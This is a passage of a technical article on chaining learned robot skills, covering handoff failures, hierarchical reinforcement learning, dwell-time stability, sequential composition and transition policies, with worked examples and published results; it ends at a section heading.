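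This failure comes from how the skills were trained. The walking skill could not call the others, and the vaulting skills were trained to cross an obstacle but not to approach or leave it. The merged network had learned each behaviour on separate terrain, and no training run had required it to switch between them.

Chen and colleagues then added practice scenes that mixed obstacles with open ground, and rewarded the robot for reaching a point beyond the obstacle. They ran 100 trials of each version, apparently in simulation:

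| Version | Switched and finished the manoeuvre |
|---|---|
| Flat-ground walking and separate skills, no practice at switching | 0% |
| Rough-ground walking and separate skills, no practice at switching | 33% |
| Practice at switching, no reward for natural movement | 51% |
| Full system | 98% |

Chen and colleagues write that the handoffs emerge purely from reward. But the reward for natural movement favoured walking up to a set trigger position near the obstacle and climbing or vaulting after it, so the designers had specified roughly where the handoff should happen, but not how.

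According to Chen and colleagues, a rival parkour controller appears to draw the robot towards any obstacle ahead, and the sight of one can make the robot go forward over it even when commanded to retreat. Their own robot backed away when given that command. They are describing a competitor's controller, and they give no failure counts for it.

The physical robot completed several courses with mixed obstacles. Indoors, it climbed onto a box and then up a staircase. Outdoors, it crossed grass, went up some steps and climbed a higher obstacle. The team gives no success counts for these courses. It reports that the robot does worse when obstacles overlap or are close together, which leaves little room between one handoff between skills and the next.

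A robot's sensors can also shrink a skill's initiation set. In simulation, a climbing skill that received an exact scan of the terrain got onto a 75-centimetre box 98.6 percent of the time. A version that used a simulated chest camera succeeded only 33.4 percent of the time, because the camera's movement made the height of the box hard to judge. On a 60-centimetre box, both succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. A high-level policy that relied on the scan-based version's initiation set would send a camera-equipped robot at boxes it usually cannot climb.

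Tests of recent soccer robots provide more hardware results, though they don't isolate handoffs between skills. *HierKick* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a high-level policy that adjusts a frozen motion controller's target speed five times a second. The system scored in 95.2 percent of trials in the simulator used for training, 89.8 percent in a second simulator and 80 percent on a physical Booster T1 humanoid. Common causes of failure included a partly hidden ball, glare that distorted the depth measurements and a foot slipping on the final step, which are familiar problems of sensing and grip rather than new manoeuvres.

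In *DAVIS*, Jin, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained shooting and dribbling as separate networks for another humanoid, the Noetix E1. On the physical robot, 87 of 147 shots went in and 58 of 84 dribbling runs succeeded. If the robot loses sight of the ball and no recovery behaviour is active, it switches to a default walking policy. The team does not report how often this switch succeeds.

### A humanoid started off the ground

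Public incidents are hard to use as evidence unless the operator has explained the cause, as happened with a Unitree H1 humanoid nicknamed DeREK. The news site VnExpress, in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, reports on a video of the robot flailing its limbs. Cix Liv, who posted the video and works on technology for piloting fighting robots remotely with a virtual-reality headset, later blamed human error: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground."

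On this account, someone started the controller in a state it could not handle. A standing or walking robot corrects its balance by pushing against the floor. In the air, the same leg movements affect the body differently, so the controller may keep making large corrections for an error that does not go away. This mechanism is an inference, since Liv named the cause but did not describe what happened inside the controller. VnExpress adds that nobody has independently verified the clip and that some people suspected a publicity stunt.

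Liv does not mention switching between skills, but the same problem can arise during a handoff. In the language of options, the operator started a policy outside its initiation set. Checking that the feet were bearing weight might have prevented this. More general conditions for safe switching also have to cover the robot's speed and how it moves after the switch.

### Which attempts reach the public

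Videos can make a handoff look much more reliable than it is. If a transition works 60 percent of the time, a team that films five attempts has a 99 percent chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.4⁵). Even if it works only 20 percent of the time, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance. The fighting and parkour videos are therefore good evidence that these transitions are possible on hardware, but they give almost no information about how often the transitions fail.

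A robot's behaviour also depends on its physical condition. Haarnoja and colleagues found that their robots behaved differently as the battery ran down, which limited play to between 5 and 10 minutes per charge. The hip joints loosened over time and the robots needed regular maintenance, so a video filmed on a full battery just after a repair shows the robot at its best.

Published counts depend on which attempts the team includes. Jin and colleagues used a tether or a staff member to protect the robot, stopped unsafe runs and restarted them from the same initial conditions. They do not say whether a stopped run counts as a failure. If, for example, they left out 20 stopped shooting attempts, counting those as failures would lower the success rate from 59 to 52 percent.

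Researchers also tend to publish the controller that worked. Haarnoja and colleagues tested a wide range of prototype controllers, and to limit the damage they fitted bumpers to their robots and replaced the hook-shaped forearms, which snagged on cables. The published matches show the final controller, and the prototypes appear mainly where the team explains why it added penalties. Word choice can hide this selection. The team calls the foot pivot emergent and treats the forward lean as a problem to correct, although both arose because they helped the simulated robot move faster.

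Incident videos have the opposite bias, because people share the most violent ones. Liv asked viewers to make the DeREK clip go viral to help pay for repairs. Neither kind of video gives a failure rate. To measure one, a team would have to set the number of attempts in advance, report all of them, and count stopped runs as failures. Gigliotti and colleagues also recommend measuring the handoff separately from the skills on either side, including how often it succeeds, how much time and movement it takes, and how far it displaces the robot.

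## Why good skills can combine into a system with different properties

Skills that work well alone can make a poor system when chained. Counting failed handoffs measures how often a chain breaks but doesn't explain why. Reinforcement learning and control theory offer some explanations, using examples simple enough to work out by hand. Control theory also gives a condition under which a chain always reaches its goal, though learned skills seldom meet it.

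### Optimal skills in a suboptimal chain

In an invented example, a drone strikes a ball and then has to recover. An upright strike earns 8 points, and recovery fails after 1 percent of such strikes. A flip earns 10 points, but recovery fails after 20 percent of flips. Every failed recovery ends in a fall, which loses 20 points.

| Strike | Points for the strike | Recovery fails | Average for the whole task |
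|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 8 | 1% | 8 − 0.01 × 20 = 7.8 |
| Flip | 10 | 20% | 10 − 0.20 × 20 = 6 |
| Flip, with a better recovery skill | 10 | 2% | 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.6 |

Training that rewards the strike skill only for the strike will favour the flip, which scores 10 points against 8 for the upright strike. Over the whole task, however, the upright strike scores higher, with 7.8 points against 6. Neither skill is faulty. The strike skill earns as much as it can under its own reward, and the recovery skill may recover from a tumble as well as any controller could.

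A recovery skill that fails after only 2 percent of flips reverses the ranking. The two strikes rank equally when recovery fails after 11 percent of flips. An engineer therefore can't tell whether the robot has learned the right strike by examining the strike skill alone.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) defines two standards that separate these cases. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of all the policies that fit a given division into skills. It is recursively optimal if each skill is optimal for its own reward, given how the skills below it in the hierarchy behave. With the weaker recovery skill, flipping is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

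In Dietterich's example, a robot has to leave one room and reach a goal in the next, and it loses 1 point per move. Two doors connect the rooms. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. A skill called Exit gets the same reward for leaving by either door, so it heads for the nearer one. Suppose the robot starts 3 moves from the lower door and 5 from the upper. Exit takes the lower door, and the robot loses 9 points over the whole trip, when it would have lost only 7 by using the upper door.

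Recursive optimality lets engineers train and reuse a skill without knowing what will come before or after it, but it doesn't guarantee that the combined behaviour is optimal. Engineers who train robot skills separately accept the same trade-off.

The designer can close the gap by adding the value of each end state to the skill's reward. For Exit, these values are −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one. For the drone's strike skill, they are −0.2 after an upright strike and −4 after a flip, which are the average penalties for falling in each case. But the designer has to know these values, which change whenever the later skill changes. With the better recovery skill, the value after a flip rises to −0.4.

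Dietterich describes an earlier method, by Dean and Lin, that starts with guesses for the end values, solves for the skills, updates the guesses and repeats. It is guaranteed to reach a hierarchically optimal policy, but the repeated solving may take as long as solving the whole problem at once.

With learned skills, such a cycle could also get stuck. Suppose the strike skill already avoids flips because of the −4. The recovery skill then never practises after a flip, so it keeps failing after 20 percent of them. The system stays at 7.8 points although it could reach 9.6. Training the strike skill first, on its own reward, avoids this because the recovery skill then has to practise on flips. Zhang and colleagues trained their real Attack and Hover skills in that order. But if no recovery skill could get its failure rate below 11 percent, this order would leave the system with the worse strike.

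Two versions of a skill can earn the same reward but leave the robot in different states, which changes the problem that the high-level policy has to solve. Dietterich's algorithm breaks these ties in a fixed order so that it always arrives at the same policy. Neural network training has no such rule, so details that don't affect the reward, such as which way a hovering drone faces, can differ from run to run.

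A poorly chosen end condition can trap the robot in a loop. Suppose the skill for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, and its reward treats both endings alike. A door is nearer than the goal from most positions, so the robot walks back into the first room. The Exit skill then returns it to the second room, and the cycle repeats forever, even though both skills succeed by their own definitions every time. Dietterich found this kind of mistake easy to make. The remedy was to count only the goal as a success and subtract a fixed penalty, such as 100 points, for ending anywhere else.

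Even a hierarchically optimal policy can fall short of the best possible one, as with the stuck door that Klissarov and colleagues describe. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, use a theorem by Fruit and Lazaric that expresses the loss in terms of regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy:

total regret = regret in choosing among the skills + T × (V − V_skills)

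Here T is the number of time steps, V is the best achievable average reward per step, and V_skills is the best average achievable with the available skills. If V is 1.0 and V_skills is 0.9, the robot falls 1,000 points short of the best achievable total over 10,000 steps, however well the high-level policy learns to choose among the skills. Training the high-level policy further can reduce only the first term.

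### Stable controllers that become unstable together

Stable controllers can also combine into an unstable system. A controller is stable if it brings the system back to a target state after a disturbance and keeps it there. Liberzon and Morse (1999) survey what happens when a system switches between controllers in *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems*. Lin and Antsaklis (2009) explain in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* that the state can grow without limit under some switching sequences, even if every controller is stable on its own.

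A small example shows how. Let the state be two numbers, x and y, which are both zero at the target. Two controllers change the state at each time step by multiplying it by one of these matrices:

A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

Controller A turns (x, y) into (2y, 0), and controller B turns it into (0, 2x). Either one, used twice in a row, brings any state to (0, 0). But if the system starts at (1, 0) and alternates between them, beginning with B, the state goes

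(1, 0) → (0, 2) → (4, 0) → (0, 8) → (16, 0)

Each controller's first step removes one kind of error but creates a larger error of the other kind, which its second step would remove. The system always switches controllers before that second step, and the other controller doubles the remaining error. The error therefore quadruples every two steps and reaches 1,024 times its original size after ten.

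Running each controller for at least two steps solves the problem. Engineers call such a minimum the dwell time. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give a formula for it. Leaving disturbances aside, they assume that every controller satisfies

size of the state after t steps ≤ κ × ρᵗ × starting size

The number κ (kappa), which is at least 1, allows for temporary growth. The number ρ (rho), which is less than 1, sets how quickly the state then shrinks. If each controller runs for at least τ steps, the state shrinks from one switch to the next as long as κρ^τ is less than 1, which means

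τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

With κ = 4 and ρ = 0.8, the right-hand side is about 6.2, so the dwell time must be at least seven steps, or 0.14 seconds for a drone that receives 50 commands a second. After six steps the state could be 5 percent larger than at the last switch, but after seven it is at least 16 percent smaller.

Meeting the minimum exactly leaves little protection against disturbances such as gusts of wind. Let D be the limit on the lasting error that disturbances can cause under a single controller. With switching, Nakamura and colleagues' limit becomes

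(κ / (1 − κρ^τ) + 1) × D

For the same κ and ρ, this worst-case limit is about 26 times D with a dwell time of seven steps and about 6 times D with fourteen. A real robot might do much better.

A strict dwell time would be awkward for a robot that sometimes has to react at once. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that a system that switches between stable linear systems is itself stable if it switches slowly enough on average. (A system is linear if doubling the state doubles the response.) The usual condition allows at most N₀ + t/τₐ switches in the first t seconds, where τₐ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for bursts. With N₀ = 3 and τₐ = 0.5 seconds, a robot could switch up to 23 times in the first ten seconds, with a few of those switches in quick succession.

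A set of controllers needs no dwell time if a single measure, similar to energy, falls under every controller, because then no order of switching can make it rise. Lin and Antsaklis add that every set of linear controllers that is stable under arbitrary switching has such a measure, although it may be hard to find. One easy case is a set of stable linear controllers that give the same result in any order. Order matters for A and B, since B followed by A gives (4x, 0), while A followed by B gives (0, 4y).

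For a linear system with two state variables, an engineer can establish stability by checking each controller alone and every repeating pattern of switching. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) concerns larger systems, where an irregular sequence can be unstable even though every repeating one is stable. A drone has more than two state variables, including position, tilt, speed and spin, so success in any number of regular Pass, Set and Attack sequences would not prove that irregular ones are safe.

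Testing controllers separately can also make their combination look worse than it is. Suppose one controller doubles x and divides y by 4 at each step, and another divides x by 4 and doubles y. Each is unstable alone, but alternating them halves both numbers every two steps.

Instability from repeated switching probably explains few of the failures that researchers have counted in robots, because most of them happened at a single handoff. The temporary error growth that κ allows may be more relevant. If a skill can make an error four times as large before shrinking it, an early handoff may leave the robot in a state where the next skill doesn't work.

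### Chains that always reach their goal

Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, set out a condition that prevents this kind of failed handoff. Each controller has a goal, the state or set of states to which it brings the system, and a domain, the states from which it can do so. (The domain is what later work on skills calls the initiation set.) One controller prepares another if its goal lies entirely inside the other's domain:

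goal(1) ⊂ domain(2)

Suppose a Grasp skill works whenever the robot is within 0.8 metres of a can. If a Drive skill always stops the robot between 0.55 and 0.75 metres away, Grasp will work every time. If Drive stops it between 0.55 and 0.85 metres away, the average distance of 0.7 metres is still within reach, but the robot will sometimes stop more than 0.8 metres away. Drive is then complete, but Grasp cannot start.

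The designer builds the chain backwards from the final goal, as Konidaris and Barto's software later did, and gives higher priority to controllers nearer that goal. At every moment, the robot runs the highest-priority controller whose domain contains the current state.

The active controller moves the state towards its own goal, which lies inside the domain of a higher-priority controller. The state eventually enters that domain, and the higher-priority controller takes over. Since there are only finitely many controllers, the highest-priority one eventually takes control and brings the system to the final goal, whichever domain the state started in. The chain is also safe if no controller lets the state leave its domain and no domain contains a collision.

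The robot chooses a controller based on its current state instead of following a stored plan. If someone knocks it off course, it runs whichever controller suits the new state, as long as that state is still inside one of the controllers' domains.

Burridge and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with three motorised joints and a flat paddle. Someone threw a ping-pong ball into its workspace, and the robot had to bring the ball to rest on the paddle at a chosen spot on the far side of a thin horizontal beam. The robot could not carry the ball across, so it had to bat the ball over the beam, move the paddle underneath, and meet the ball on the other side.

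The team used 11 controllers. Nine were versions of the same juggling controller with different target positions, including one that knocked the ball over the beam. The other two finished the task by catching the ball and then holding it on the paddle. The holding controller could not take over directly from juggling because a juggled ball bounced too high, so the team added the catching controller between them to take the energy out of the bounce.

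The team ran 60 trials of each of three set-ups:

| Set-up | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Controllers that met the condition, careful throws | 49 (82%) |
| Back-up controllers added, careful throws | 57 (95%) |
| Further back-up controllers, wild throws | 23 (38%) |

The first set-up would not have failed if the theory had applied exactly, but the team could not calculate the domains and had to estimate them from simulations and experiments. The robot lost five balls while batting them over the beam and six between catching and holding.

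The back-up controllers covered larger regions, and the team had no proof that they were safe. They still improved the success rate by returning stray balls to the region covered by the original chain. The team also made the conditions for starting a catch stricter, which may explain part of the improvement.

Most of the wild throws failed because the paddle could not reach the ball in time. The robot successfully handled 23 of the 25 balls that landed near the paddle. The domains described the ball's position and speed but not the paddle's, so a ball could be inside a domain and still be out of reach.

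The robot also retried failed catches, although it had no separate routine for this. When a ball bounced out of the catching controller's domain, the priority rule reactivated a juggling controller, which prepared another attempt. In the second set-up, the robot recovered from 52 failed catches this way. Anyone who knew the rule could have predicted this, so the retries would not meet the surprise condition for emergence.

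In the first set-up, the team also counted 98 brief switches to the wrong controller and back, which happened when the cameras misjudged the ball's position. These switches made the paddle shift visibly from side to side while the ball was in the air. They did little harm, because only the paddle's movement at the moment of contact affects the ball, and by then the robot had almost always returned to the right controller. A walking robot pushes against the ground for most of each stride, so the same switching could disturb it much more.

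### Why blending has no similar guarantee

The proof for chains depends on each controller running alone until the next takes over. In a blend, several controllers act at once, so the system is not guaranteed to reach any of their goals or stay inside any of their domains.

With the matrices A and B, an equal blend of the two controllers turns (x, y) into (y, x) if the robot's response is proportional to its commands. Starting from (1, 0), the state then alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever, although either controller alone would bring it to zero in two steps. If the matrices contained 3 in place of 2, each controller alone would still bring the state to zero in two steps, but the equal blend would multiply it by 2.25 every two steps.

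For linear systems, Lin and Antsaklis report that a set of controllers is stable under every switching sequence exactly when it is stable under every blend, including blends whose weights change over time. Controllers that are unsafe under rapid switching are therefore also unsafe under some blends. In the example with 3s, the state grows even when the weights never change, so a dwell time does not always make blending safe.

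Blending can also turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. If one skill steers the robot left around a post and another steers it right, averaging their commands steers it straight into the post.

Designers can also blend the rewards instead of the commands. In Matthews and colleagues' system, the high-level policy sets the weights of several reward functions, and a single network learns to act on any mixture of them. They write that mixing even two reward functions can produce behaviour that neither produces alone.

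An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a drone can hit the ball hard and tumble, hover without hitting the ball, or hit it gently while staying upright:

| Behaviour | Reward for ball speed | Reward for steadiness | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard hit and tumble | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Hover | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Gentle upright hit | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A drone rewarded only for speed hits hard, and one rewarded only for steadiness hovers. The drone hits gently only when the two rewards are mixed, so a designer who tested each reward separately would not have seen this behaviour.

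Matthews and colleagues give this point as a reason for their design but did not test it separately. Their experiments show that mixtures can be useful. They trained agents to play NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, with up to five rewards for behaviours such as exploring, eating and finding better armour. As they added rewards, performance generally rose, but it fell for a version that could follow only one reward at a time.

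The added flexibility makes testing harder. With three possible settings for each of five weights, the high-level policy can select up to 243 mixtures. Testing each of the five rewards separately would cover only a few of these mixtures.

### Assumptions that learned skills break

Most of these guarantees come from work on controllers whose behaviour engineers can describe with equations. The dwell-time formula, for instance, assumes that every controller steers towards the same target state. GoTo and Hover send a drone to different places, so it starts each skill with a new error to correct, and Attack is not meant to steady the drone at all.

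An engineer could treat Attack as an unstable controller and limit how often the drone uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Attack triples the drone's error, and that Hover has the κ of 4 and ρ of 0.8 used above. Hover must then run for 12 steps, or 0.24 seconds, to guarantee that the error is smaller than it was before Attack began.

The calculation also assumes that Hover reduces large and small errors by the same proportion. Real rotors have a maximum thrust, so a drone takes longer to halve a very large error than a small one. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2022), in *Instability of Dwell-Time Constrained Switched Nonlinear Systems*, show that a dwell time may then fail to ensure stability, even when all the controllers share a stable target.

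Suppose every switch doubles the error, and the new skill can remove at most 3 units before the next switch. An error of 2 grows to 4 and then shrinks to 1. An error of 4 grows to 8 and falls only to 5, then grows to 10 and falls to 7, so it increases overall. A longer dwell time (the time between switches) lets the system handle larger errors, but errors above the new limit would still grow.

Engineers also seldom know κ and ρ for a learned skill. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) points out that calculating a safe dwell time usually requires full knowledge of how the system responds. The paper's algorithm estimates the dwell time from data instead, but only for linear systems. A neural network's response can change abruptly between two similar states, so estimates from one set of trials may not hold elsewhere.

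Sequential composition suits learned skills better because it doesn't require linear controllers or a shared target. But the designer must know each skill's domain and describe the state completely enough to tell whether the robot is inside it. In the kitchen chains that Wagh and colleagues tested, a domain defined only by the positions of the arm and the object would have wrongly included states in which an open drawer made the next skill fail.

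Skills can also be trained on the assumption that they will run for longer than they do. Matthews and colleagues train their network to pursue each mixture of rewards as though it would last for the rest of the game, although the high-level policy may change the mixture after a single step. A robot skill trained this way might begin a manoeuvre that succeeds only if nothing interrupts it.

Retraining a skill can change its domain, its goal and its response to errors, so engineers must recheck the conditions after each update. For a large network, they usually do this by running trials, which can support a guarantee that holds with a stated probability but not one that covers every state.

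## Specifying and constraining a chain of skills

Engineers can rarely prove that learned skills will work together, but they can specify what each skill has to achieve, test whether it does, and calculate what the results imply for the chain. Testing against such a specification would detect a robot that stops out of reach of its target, but it would detect the drones' somersault only if someone had thought to rule it out.

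### A success rate for every skill

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, set out a method for this. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, extended it to systems that observe only part of their surroundings. Each skill gets four requirements:

- entry conditions, the states in which it may start;
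- exit conditions, the states in which it should end;
- a time limit;
- a minimum success probability p.

A skill meets its specification if, from every entry state, it reaches an exit state in time with a probability of at least p. The skills must also fit together, so if any exit state of one skill is an entry state of another, all of the first skill's exit states must be entry states of the second. Sequential composition has a similar rule, but it assumes that a controller always reaches its goal.

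The method represents the task as a simple map. From each point on the map, a skill leads to the next point with probability p and to failure with probability 1 − p. Neary and colleagues prove that if every skill meets its specification, the real system completes the task at least as often as the map predicts. For m skills in a row, this means

chance of completing the task ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Suppose a volleyball team must complete Pass, Set and Attack 95 percent of the time. If the three skills have equal targets, each must succeed about 98.3 percent of the time, because 0.983³ is about 0.95. This calculation does not require failures to be independent, because each skill must meet its target from every entry state.

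This also reduces retesting after an update, because the guarantee for the chain still holds if the retrained skill meets its specification. Engineers need to test only that skill. The real system may do better than the guarantee, because the map counts every missed exit condition as a failure of the whole task. A household robot whose Pick skill can drive the last few metres would sometimes recover from such a miss.

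### When a skill misses its target

The designer sets a target success probability for the whole task, and software works out a target for each skill. It chooses the targets with the lowest sum that still allow some route to the goal with the required probability. For three skills in a row and a required probability of 95 percent, each target is 98.3 percent. If one skill can't get beyond 96 percent, the other two must reach about 99.5 percent. If it can't get beyond 94 percent, the system needs another route, because the chain would fall short even if the other two never failed.

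Neary and colleagues tested this in a simulated labyrinth where some rooms contained lava and the system had to reach the goal 95 percent of the time. The software first chose the shortest route, which used four skills, and set a target success rate of 97 percent for the skill that crosses the upper lava room. Each action had a 10 percent chance of turning into a different one, so the robot sometimes slipped into the lava. After its full allowance of 500,000 training steps, the skill succeeded only 88 percent of the time.

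The software then treated 88 percent as that skill's limit and recalculated. It switched to a longer route that avoided the lava and used five other skills, and trained those until the system met its 95 percent target. Training took fewer than 2 million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single network. Neary and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair because they gave the entry and exit conditions only to the chain. If no route had worked, the designers could have accepted more failures, allowed more training or divided the task further.

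The theorem requires each skill's success rate from its worst entry state, but the team estimated an average from 300 runs with random starts. Suppose a skill has ten equally likely entry states and succeeds 99 percent of the time from nine of them but 80 percent from the tenth. Its average success rate is 97.1 percent, yet it will fail a fifth of the time if the preceding skill always ends in the tenth state.

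Measuring a skill over a limited number of runs adds further uncertainty. A skill that succeeds in 295 of 300 runs appears to meet the 98.3 percent target, but its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 96.5 percent. A chain of three skills at that rate would have a guaranteed success rate of only about 90 percent. In the labyrinth, the predictions closely matched the measured success of the whole system, so these problems were small there.

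A success target can also catch some kinds of reward exploitation. In a version of the labyrinth with a rolling ball, the ball lost points at every step according to its distance from the exit. A skill could have reduced this loss by steering the ball into the lava to end the run early. The team foresaw this and added a penalty, but testing the success rate would also have exposed the problem.

### A somersault between two acceptable states

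Entry and exit conditions specify where a skill starts and ends, but not what happens in between. For example, Attack might start when the ball is falling within reach, and end when the ball is flying towards the opponents' court and the drone is in a state from which Hover can recover. A somersault during Attack meets these conditions, because Zhang and colleagues trained Hover on Attack's hits and it would therefore be able to recover from a tumble.

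Limiting the drone's tilt, the angle between its upward axis and the vertical, to 120 degrees would exclude the somersault, because tilt reaches 180 degrees halfway through a full flip. It would still allow the fast shot worked out earlier, which needs about 90 degrees. The limit must also apply to Hover, which probably controls most of the somersault.

Designers can write such limits in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, uses contracts that require a guarantee to hold in every run where an assumption holds. One of its example rules requires that an object never slow down during a run, and "tilt never exceeds 120 degrees" has the same form.

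Neary and colleagues note that requirements in temporal logic can be rewritten as requirements to reach certain states, so their theorem can also cover limits on what happens along the way. For the tilt limit, the designer adds a marker to the state description that starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 if the tilt exceeds 120 degrees. The exit conditions of Attack and Hover require the marker to be 0.

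But someone has to think of tilt first, and none of Attack's listed penalties covered pitch. The table applies the two kinds of condition to behaviours from earlier cases:

| Unplanned behaviour | Do entry and exit conditions catch it? | What the designer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Set sends the ball over the net | Yes, if the ball must end near the attacker | Nothing |
| Pick drives across the room | Yes, if the planner checks the entry conditions | Nothing, or a limit on driving distance |
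| Drone somersaults and recovers | No | A tilt limit for Attack and Hover |
| Humanoid runs in a way that breaks its knee gears | No | A limit on knee torque |
| Kitchen robot parks exactly at its maximum reach | No, because it meets the exit condition | A safety margin in the exit condition |
| Drone comes to rest facing sideways | No | A required direction in the exit condition |

A network may still violate a limit that its designers have stated. Designers can end a training run without a reward when the robot violates the limit, and then test how often violations still occur. They can also remove the actions that would cause a violation, as Nouri and colleagues did when they stopped a reaching skill from closing the gripper.

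### Extra policies for the handoff

If a skill often stops outside the next skill's entry conditions, engineers can leave both skills unchanged and train a short policy to run between them. In *Composing Complex Skills by Learning Transition Policies*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained one such transition policy for each next skill and used it regardless of which skill had run before.

A transition policy is hard to train on the next skill's success alone, because that reward arrives late and seldom. The team therefore trained a second network, the proximity predictor, to estimate how close the robot is to a good starting state. The target value is

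proximity = δⁿ

where n is the number of steps still needed and δ is slightly below 1. States on the way to a failed attempt get a target of 0. The transition policy earns a reward whenever the predicted proximity rises.

Without transition policies, a simulated arm that had to pick up five blocks in turn picked up an average of 0.99, because the first pick left it in a pose from which the second failed. With them, it averaged 4.84. Transition policies also raised a simulated two-legged walker's average number of successes from 0.49 to 3.14 in a task that combined walking and jumping over kerbs.

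The repair also produced unplanned behaviour. Early in training, the predictor gave high scores to unfamiliar states, so the transition policies steered the robot towards them, and some transitions grew to about 50 steps. As these attempts failed, the predictor learned to score such states lower, and the transitions became shorter.

Transition policies can't repair every handoff between skills. Training one requires that random exploration occasionally finds a good starting state for the next skill, and that each skill outputs a signal showing whether it succeeded. A transition policy may also fail if something outside the robot has to change. In the kitchen chains that Wagh and colleagues tested, for example, moving the arm to a better pose would not have closed the drawer.

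Tidd, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Setup Policies*, trained a similar connecting policy for a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk up to a 50-centimetre block and jump over it. Their setup policy also learns when to hand over. Its reward uses the jumping skill's own estimate V of how much reward it can expect from the current state:

reward = βV × (1 − min(αA², 1))

Here α and β are constants, and A measures how wrong the estimate turns out to be over the next step. Such estimates tend to be too optimistic in unfamiliar states, so the formula gives less reward where they are unreliable. This reward led to an average of 78.7 percent success over three training runs, compared with 63.9 percent for V alone.

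In the main comparison, switching directly from walking to jumping succeeded 1.5 percent of the time. Adding the earlier kind of transition policy raised this to 51.3 percent, and using a setup policy instead raised it to 82.2 percent. When the team stopped rewarding the setup policy for what happened after the handover, success fell to 12.3 percent. A connecting policy, like any other skill, can therefore cause problems that appear only after another skill takes control.

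Setup policies also raised success on a random sequence of five obstacles from 1.9 to 71.2 percent. Most of that gain came from the jump; without it in the sequence, success rose only from 68.2 to 76.7 percent. The robot received the exact start of each obstacle from the simulator, whereas a physical robot would have to estimate it from its sensors. Many of the remaining failures occurred when the robot arrived from another obstacle in a state that the setup policy had not been trained on. A connecting policy also has an initiation set, so, like the skills it connects, it can fail when it starts outside that set.

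These methods choose the moment of the handoff or wait for a skill to finish. Gigliotti and colleagues want a planner to be able to request a switch at any moment without first stopping the robot. They train a single policy, which they call a bridge, to connect a whole set of frozen skills. For the humanoid, they cut gaps out of recorded human movements and train the bridge to fill them. Some gaps lie between two different recordings, so the bridge practises connecting movements that no person performed in sequence. They score the bridge on both the state it reaches and what happens just afterwards.

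In another of their tests, a cart must swing a pole upright and then balance it, and the balancing skill works only when the pole is nearly vertical. The bridge brings the pole into that narrow range. For now, its targets come from a short list for each skill, so it doesn't choose freely where to enter the next one. Without success counts, nobody can yet compare the bridges' reliability with that of transition or setup policies.

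### Changing the skills instead

Engineers can also retrain the skills to fit each other. In policy chaining, they train each skill to start from the states where the previous one ends. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* that this works poorly for long chains. A skill that starts from a wider range of states tends to end in a wider range too, so each skill in the chain has to cover more states than the one before.

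Their remedy, terminal-state regularisation, also trains each skill to finish where the next one can start. A network D learns to tell states from which the next skill has succeeded from states in which the current skill usually ends. The current skill then receives an additional reward when it finishes:

total reward = usual reward + λ × D(final state)

The constant λ sets the size of this bonus. For example, the bonus encourages a robot that assembles furniture to leave the remaining parts in order instead of knocking them across the workspace.

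The team compared the two methods on a simulated robot arm that assembled a table and a chair in four steps each. When skills were only retrained from their predecessors' end states, the arm completed the table 59 percent of the time and never completed the chair. With the additional reward, it completed the table 87 percent of the time and the chair 56 percent. Both methods needed 100 million more training steps after the skills had been trained separately. The arm also returned to a fixed pose after each assembly step, so the results mainly concern the positions of the furniture parts.

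If applied to volleyball, the method might not remove the somersault. It would discourage Attack from ending in a tumble only until Hover learned to recover from one, after which D would score those states highly.

Retraining a skill can make it worse in situations it used to handle. *MESSI* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulated soccer player with eight skills in one network. It compared retraining the whole network against adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to a frozen copy. The adapter switches on when the skill changes, and a learned rule later switches it off.

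| Method | Successful shots straight after dribbling | Successful shots from a normal start |
|---|---|---|
| Direct switch, no further training | 19.8% | 77.9% |
| Retrain the whole network | 57.3% | 54.8% |
| A separate adapter for each pair of skills | 67.8% | 77.9% |
| One adapter shared by all pairs | 61.8% | 77.9% |

Retraining improved the handoff but lowered performance on ordinary shots by 23 percentage points. The adapters avoid this loss because the original network runs unchanged whenever they are off. Just after a switch, however, the adapters are on, and the player runs a modified network that tests of the original network don't cover.

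Training a skill from other skills' end states has had smaller drawbacks in some systems. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026), this training raised the success rate of kicks after dribbling from 78.0 to 87.5 percent. From standard starts, the versions with and without it differed by only 1 or 2 points in kicking and dribbling, so ordinary tests would have missed most of the benefit. The version with this training was worse at trapping fast passes, even from standard starts.

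*PingpongDuo* (2026) uses the idea in both directions for humanoid robots that play table tennis doubles. Footwork training starts from the states that a swing leaves, and striking training starts from states reached during footwork. Images from the physical robots show four consecutive returns in a rally with a human, but one rally is little evidence of how often the handoffs fail.

### Monitoring skills in use

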